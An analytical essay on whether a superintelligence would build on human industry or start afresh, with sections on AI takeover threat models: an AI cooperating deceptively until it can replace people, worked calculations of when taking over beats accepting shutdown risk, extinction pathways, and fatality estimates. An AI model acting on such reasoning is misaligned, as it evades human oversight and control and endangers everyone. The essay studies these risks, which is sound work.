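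The researchers measured reuse by comparing each agent's solution with a single reference solution, so an equally good but different solution would have scored badly. Their measure of duplication is stricter. They counted a duplicate only when the agent avoided an existing function but called at least 80% of the functions that the existing function relied on. So even the agents that duplicated a function used existing parts, rewriting one layer of the library and keeping the layers beneath it.

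Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found a similar difference between agents and people. They scored how closely new functions in 617 proposed changes to an open-source project resembled existing ones. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. The result comes from a single project, though, and two similar functions can both be necessary.

People duplicate code too. Spolsky says that everyone on a programming team has a different function for splitting up text, because writing one is easier than working out how somebody else's works. An agent with a single task has the same reason to write its own, and somebody else has to maintain the extra copy. A superintelligence that owned the whole system would have to maintain the duplicates itself, so it would have more reason to look for existing code to reuse.

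Better agents may also reuse more. Of the four models in Ma and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's reused the most and solved the most steps. With the better of the two sets of tools, it used 76% of the library functions in the reference solution and fully solved 72% of the steps. Alibaba's Qwen model, with the same tools, used 51% and solved 30%. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and understanding a task better might help an agent both find the right functions and solve the task, without one causing the other.

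### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Yudkowsky and Vinding discuss, is the best-known AI to learn without human examples. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design that they had trained to predict human experts' moves. The human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program could beat it within a day of training.

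The researchers then trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, during which it played 29 million games against itself. It won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games and relied on some hand-designed features. Human examples gave a quick start but may have made the final program worse. The match can't confirm this, because the hand-designed features may also have affected the result.

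AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard sequences that people play in the corners of the board, then later played previously unknown variations more often than those. A designer who starts without human knowledge may therefore still arrive at some human solutions because they are good.

The researchers list what they did give the program: the rules, a way of scoring finished games, a network matched to the grid of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position produces an equivalent one. They also based the network on existing designs for recognising images. The program used a great deal of computing as well. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so if games averaged 200 moves, playing the 4.9 million games of the first three-day run one after another would have taken more than 12 years.

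All that practice was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly from its rules. The designer of a chip plant still needs some trial and error on real equipment, because no computer can simulate the plant that well.

Since 2017, the most general AI systems have depended more on human examples. Companies train large language models on enormous amounts of human writing, then refine them with examples and preferences from experts. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, acknowledge how general these systems have become, but expect the next ones to learn mainly from their own experience. They think the usefulness of human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit", in a passage quoted by Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*

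David Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company valued at $5 billion (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). He wants to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*). It would learn partly by using internal simulations to predict the results of its actions. This is probably the most direct attempt to build an AI that starts without human knowledge, but the company works largely in secret, so its progress is hard to judge.

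Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* quotes an interview in which Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and self-teaching systems to a renewable energy source. Countries usually burn fossil fuels while they build wind farms, so his comparison fits the intermediate view better than the idea of starting from scratch. His company also depends on investors, experienced researchers and, presumably, ordinary chips.

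Richard Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes his view that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. If he is right, such an agent will have to learn a great deal from the real world, probably while running at first on machines that people own.

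### A genome designed from existing knowledge

Biologists have tried to redesign living things, which evolved without a designer. In 2010, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a synthetic copy of the chromosome of a bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, and put it into a living cell of a related species, as *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes. Although all the DNA in the copy was synthetic, the team still needed an existing cell to run it.

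In 2016, Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the institute reported an attempt to find the smallest set of genes on which such a cell could live. They used the available data and knowledge of biology to choose which genes to keep, then made the shortened genome in eight segments. This genome did not produce a living cell. The same review attributes the failure to how little biologists understood about what the genes did and how they affected one another.

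The team then damaged the working cell's genes using a transposon, a piece of DNA that inserts itself at random places in a genome. If cells with a damaged gene keep growing, they can live without that gene. Of 901 genes, 240 were essential and 432 were dispensable. Losing any of the other 229 slowed growth, in some cases severely.

Tests on single genes also couldn't reveal cases where two genes can each do the same necessary job, so the cell survives the loss of either but not of both. The 432 apparently dispensable genes form about 93,000 pairs, and removing both genes in any pair might have killed the cell.

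*Trimming the genomic fat* reports that the second design worked because the team kept the genes that affected growth and avoided removing both members of such pairs. After another round of damage and testing, they removed 42 more genes. The final cell had 473 genes and about half of the original DNA, but it took three hours to double instead of one. A later redesign of one segment also restored the cells' regular shape.

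When the team published the result, nobody knew exactly what 149 of those genes did, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*. A later study, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, reported that the function of about 15% of the cell's proteins was still unknown. The designers kept many parts they couldn't explain, much as Intel copied details of its factories without knowing which ones mattered.

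A superintelligence might have drawn better conclusions from the team's initial data. But if that data didn't cover a particular pair of genes, the superintelligence would still have had to test the pair, find relevant data elsewhere, or keep one of the genes to be safe.

### What the designers kept

The table lists what the designers discarded and kept in the three main cases.

| Case | Discarded | Kept |
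|---|---|---|
| Bun | The Zig code | The design, the tests and the C and C++ components |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and hand-designed features | The rules, existing network designs and ordinary computers |
| Minimal genome | 428 genes | 473 genes and a living cell to put them in |

All three projects kept a reliable way to tell whether the new version worked. Sumner had his tests, AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go, and Hutchison's team could see whether a cell grew. How much they discarded may have depended on how easy that check was to run. AlphaGo Zero could score millions of games in a few days, and it used no human games. The biologists had to make DNA and grow cells for each design, and they kept more than half of the genes. If this holds more widely, a superintelligence would discard existing designs sooner in fields where it could easily test new ones. But three cases can only suggest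 this, especially since all three projects eventually succeeded and failures like Netscape's are less likely to produce a detailed technical report.

These cases are also weak evidence about what a superintelligence would choose, because people chose the tasks. The new version of Bun had to run programs that users had already written, so it had to behave like the old version. AlphaGo Zero had to win at a game people had invented. A superintelligence that built an industry for its own use might not have to make it compatible with anything people had made.

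The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, when the instructions didn't mention the relevant functions an agent had written earlier, it reused 30% of them. It reused 68% when the researchers listed the functions and encouraged it to reuse them, but only 29% when they gave it the complete code without encouragement. An agent whose behaviour changes this much with its instructions probably has no settled preference between reusing things and starting again. Because it learned from human code, it may also have picked up some of the habits that Spolsky complained about.

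Present systems are also far less capable than a superintelligence would be. Claude needed a person to notice that its copies were deleting one another's work. A much better programmer might have avoided that mistake, and might have designed a better program than Bun instead of translating it. But it would still have needed to learn what users do with Bun, and the old code and tests would have been the quickest place to look.

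## What each answer implies for human survival

Nobody's life depended on Bun's old code, so losing it harmed no one. But people depend on farms, power stations and sunlight, which a superintelligence might want for something else. Building on existing industry could go well or badly for them, and so could starting over.

A superintelligence that used existing industry would have a reason to keep the people who run it alive, at least for a time. But people's land, electricity and food are existing resources too, and it might prefer to use them for something else. A superintelligence that built everything new might need nobody. It might soon want a city's land if it built nearby, though people might hardly notice if it built on Mars.

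### Whether an AI would destroy people it needs

An AI that killed everyone today would also kill the people who maintain its computers. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, describes a 2025 study he conducted with two colleagues. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

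They found that nuclear weapons probably wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the population to recover. An AI could perhaps combine several diseases to kill nearly everyone they infected, but it would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Some industrial gases worried the team more, because they trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

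Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating without people. In the disease scenario, it would have to hunt down the last survivors after most of the people who maintained it had died. By then, the power supplies and other systems that AI "currently depends on" would almost certainly have stopped working, according to the RAND report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

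This is a good reason to think that present AI systems couldn't cause human extinction, but the word "currently" leaves open how long that will be true. The protection also works only against an AI that needs to survive. The gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, so they might keep killing people after the AI's power had failed.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would have no need to hurry, because people who lost control to it would probably not get control back. It could rule people while they still maintained its computers, build machines to replace them, and only then decide what to do with the people. In that case, RAND's fourth requirement would delay extinction without preventing it.

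An AI could also depend on people and still treat them badly, as slave owners did with their slaves. And an AI that needed ten million engineers, miners and electricians would have no direct need for the other 99.9% of people. It would need some of them indirectly, because engineers need farmers and doctors. By Hanson's argument about specialisation, this group could be very large, but it wouldn't have to include everyone.

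### How long the need would last

People are already making themselves less necessary, because automation saves money. RAND researchers who study robotics warn that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. They also think robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger.

Suppose an AI needed 100 million workers, and automation halved that number every three years. After 30 years it would need about 100,000. Those people might have great power over the AI. For example, if only a few specialists could repair its chipmaking machines, they could stop it by refusing to work. But they would protect everyone else only if they were willing to use that power on other people's behalf, and the AI could reward them for not doing so.

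An AI that depended on people but planned to replace them would have good reason to cooperate until it could manage alone. Its good behaviour during that time would be hard to interpret, because an AI that wished people well might act in much the same way.

Waiting has risks for the AI too, because its developers might discover its plans or replace it with a newer model. Suppose it has a 30% chance of taking over now and would have a 95% chance in five years. If the risk of being shut down is 5% a year, waiting gives it a 74% chance overall, so waiting is the better choice. If the risk is 25% a year, waiting gives it only a 23% chance, so it has a reason to act now, while it still needs people. Close supervision could catch such an AI before it was ready, but could also push it into a badly prepared attempt that killed many people and then failed.

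### Trade with a stronger party

A superintelligence might also keep people alive to trade with them. The usual argument is from comparative advantage, which is why the superintelligence in the earlier example bought steel from a firm that was worse than its own robots at making everything. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this to present AI, arguing that people will stay in work because they are limited by time, while AI is limited by computing power.

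Suppose a superintelligence's robots can produce 1,000 designs or do 100 repairs in a day. The workers in a nearby town can produce 10 designs or do 100 repairs. The superintelligence needs 100 repairs a day, and the town will do them in exchange for 100 designs. Both gain, because the town could have made only 10 designs itself, and the superintelligence gives up 100 designs instead of 1,000.

A commenter under *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* points out that if AI could do the same work with fewer physical resources, it would make more sense to use the resources that keep people alive to run more AI. For example, the land and electricity that support a town's residents could instead power extra robots that did 300 repairs a day.

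| Choice | Designs per day | Repairs per day |
|---|---|---|
| Do its own repairs | 0 | 100 |
| Buy repairs from the town | 900 | 100 |
| Take the town's land and electricity | 1,000 | 300 |

The theory of comparative advantage is still correct, but it compares trading with not trading, and here the superintelligence could also take the land and electricity. Trade would be better for it if the land and electricity could support fewer than 90 repairs a day, or if taking them required too many resources. Trade would be less likely to be the better choice as its robots improved.

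People could also lose their livelihoods without any theft. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that there are far fewer horses than before the car, and that nothing in economics guarantees people wages they can live on. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies to the economics writer Noah Smith, who is more optimistic about human jobs, but even he accepts that full employment could break down if people had to compete with AI for something scarce, such as energy. If data centres outbid households for electricity, people might not be able to afford it, even though every sale was voluntary.

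*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models a world without property rights, where anyone can take all the resources of anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everyone's. Building strength uses up resources, so the AI has to do it gradually. It continues as long as the next person's resources exceed those needed to build the extra strength to take them.

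Gans then argues that such an AI might choose not to become more powerful. He assumes that it can do so only by creating a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The first AI can't be sure of controlling the second, just as people can't be sure of controlling the first, and the second might take everything for itself. So the first AI never creates it, stays weak and gets its resources by trade.

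Gans's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AI can't increase its own power without creating another AI that has different goals. Gans says the danger would return if an AI could improve itself and keep its original goals. A superintelligence might also solve the control problem that people have failed to solve. Even if the AI stayed weak, Gans goes too far in concluding that its trading couldn't make people worse off, because it could still outbid them for electricity.

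### What it would cost to spare the Earth

In 2024, Yudkowsky argued against some people's expectation that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for us. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that isn't a reason for him to pay. Offering him a biscuit for $77 wouldn't help either, since he can buy one for much less elsewhere. Similarly, Yudkowsky sees no reason to think people could use the Earth's sunlight to do more for a superintelligence than it could do for itself with the same light.

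The danger might arrive long before anyone surrounded the Sun. People now use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts. If a fusion-powered industry on Earth started at that rate and doubled it every year, after about 13 years it would give off nearly as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun. A superintelligence running that industry would not have to want people dead to kill them. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to living things would destroy them all.

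Many of Yudkowsky's critics accept this about an indifferent AI but doubt that an AI would be completely indifferent. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that could use the rest of the universe for billions of years would probably give up well under a billionth of its eventual resources by doing this. It might therefore spare people if it cared about them even slightly, or if it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing them.

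One of Yudkowsky's critics works out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things that matter little to them, such as protecting animals they will never see. But an AI could care slightly about something to do with people without wanting the people now alive to survive. A reader of the Redwood essay thinks that an AI whose training had gone badly enough for it to take over would more likely want a crude imitation of people, perhaps simulations that praised it all day. He puts the chance that it would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. The essay puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85%. Neither figure rests on much evidence, since nobody has seen what an AI with that much power would want.

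An AI that spared people might also do no more than keep them alive. The human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more energy, but an AI could still keep everyone alive in shelters while it destroyed the rest of the living world. Preserving the Earth itself would take more resources, though Redwood Research thinks that would probably also take less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

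An AI's slight concern for people might not save them if the AI made a mistake, if it valued the near future so highly that even a month's delay was a serious loss, or if it was racing other AIs. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every year, and one stops for a month to protect people. Its industry will then stay about 6% smaller than its rival's while both keep growing at that rate. That loss is far larger than a billionth, and it could be decisive in a war.

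An AI might also kill people to win or keep power, and slight concern for them would do little to stop it. Across all these routes, the Redwood essay gives a rough estimate that if AIs took over against their developers' intentions, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. The essay is, by its own description, a set of "pretty low-effort notes", so these figures are one informed person's guesses.

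### Leaving for space

A superintelligence that had somewhere else to go might have less reason to fight over the Earth. Potapov (2026) argues in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* that most discussion of AI takeover overlooks this possibility. Machines don't need air, food or mild weather. He suggests Mars as one possible site because it has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and plenty of metal-bearing rock.

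In his account, the AI's dependence on people would decline in stages. At first, an industry on Mars would use local material for its heaviest parts and import precision parts, special tools and spares from Earth. It would gradually make more of these itself. He thinks this is nearly feasible within several decades to a century if AI greatly improves robotics and planning. For most of that time, fighting people would cut the AI off from supplies it badly needed. Later it would need people less, and they would have less power to switch it off, so it would have less reason to fight them.

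Potapov builds on a model by another researcher, Saklakov, but doesn't work out the numbers. A simple version shows how the argument goes. Let *r* be what the AI gets from each year of operation, *p* the yearly chance that people shut it down, and *γ* how much it values next year compared with this one. Fighting costs *C* once and removes the risk of shutdown for good. The AI gains from fighting if

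*r*/(1 − *γ*) − *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)) > *C*

Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% a year and the AI values each year 1% less than the one before. It then gains from fighting if it would lose less than about 50 years of operation by doing so. If it expects to be out of people's reach after 50 years of cooperation, that limit falls to about 32 years, and if it expects to be out of reach after 20 years, the limit is about 16. So the prospect of getting out of reach does make fighting less attractive, as Potapov claims, and the effect is larger the sooner the AI expects it to happen.

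By the same calculation, an AI that cooperates at first could later gain from fighting. Suppose that fighting at the start of the 50-year plan would lose the AI 40 years of operation, because it would lose its suppliers, so it cooperates. Forty years later it makes nearly everything it needs, and fighting would lose it only five years. People could still shut it down during the last ten years, and removing that risk would gain it about nine years of operation, so it now benefits from fighting. Its motive for conflict is weaker than at the start, but the loss from fighting has shrunk faster. People who foresaw this might act first, while they still controlled the AI's supplies. Potapov acknowledges that neither side could easily make a promise the other would believe.

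Much of people's control in the early decades would come from transport. Even if the industry on Mars could make 99% of its own mass, building a million tonnes of it would take about 10,000 tonnes of parts from Earth. Good opportunities to send cargo to Mars come only about every 26 months, so a broken machine could stand idle for more than two years. This dependence supports Potapov's view that an AI would cooperate at first, but it also gives the AI a reason to want control of the launch sites. The Moon is only a few days away, but it has much less carbon.

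Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. If automated industry on Earth could double every year or so, as Binder calculates, a superintelligence might stop needing human help on Earth long before a Martian industry could support itself. It could then expand into space using the resources of a planet it already controlled. Mars would be the better route to independence only if people closely monitored factories on Earth but let the AI build freely on Mars, or if the AI were much more patient than its rivals.

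A superintelligence that left the Earth could still harm the people on it. Machines that had never used a human factory could build solar collectors close to the Sun and block the light that crops need. If Potapov is right, the AI would have no motive to harm people out of fear of shutdown or a need for the Earth's resources to grow. But his argument gives it no reason to leave a gap in the collectors, and he says that alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, would remain.

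Rivalry could undo much of the benefit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to seize resources beyond the Earth among the challenges of rapid technological progress. If whoever first built industry in space could claim the best sites or stop others from following, several governments and AIs would have reason to get there quickly. Each might then be willing to fight for sole control of the Earth's factories and launch sites, because the head start they gave would be worth far more than the Earth's own resources.
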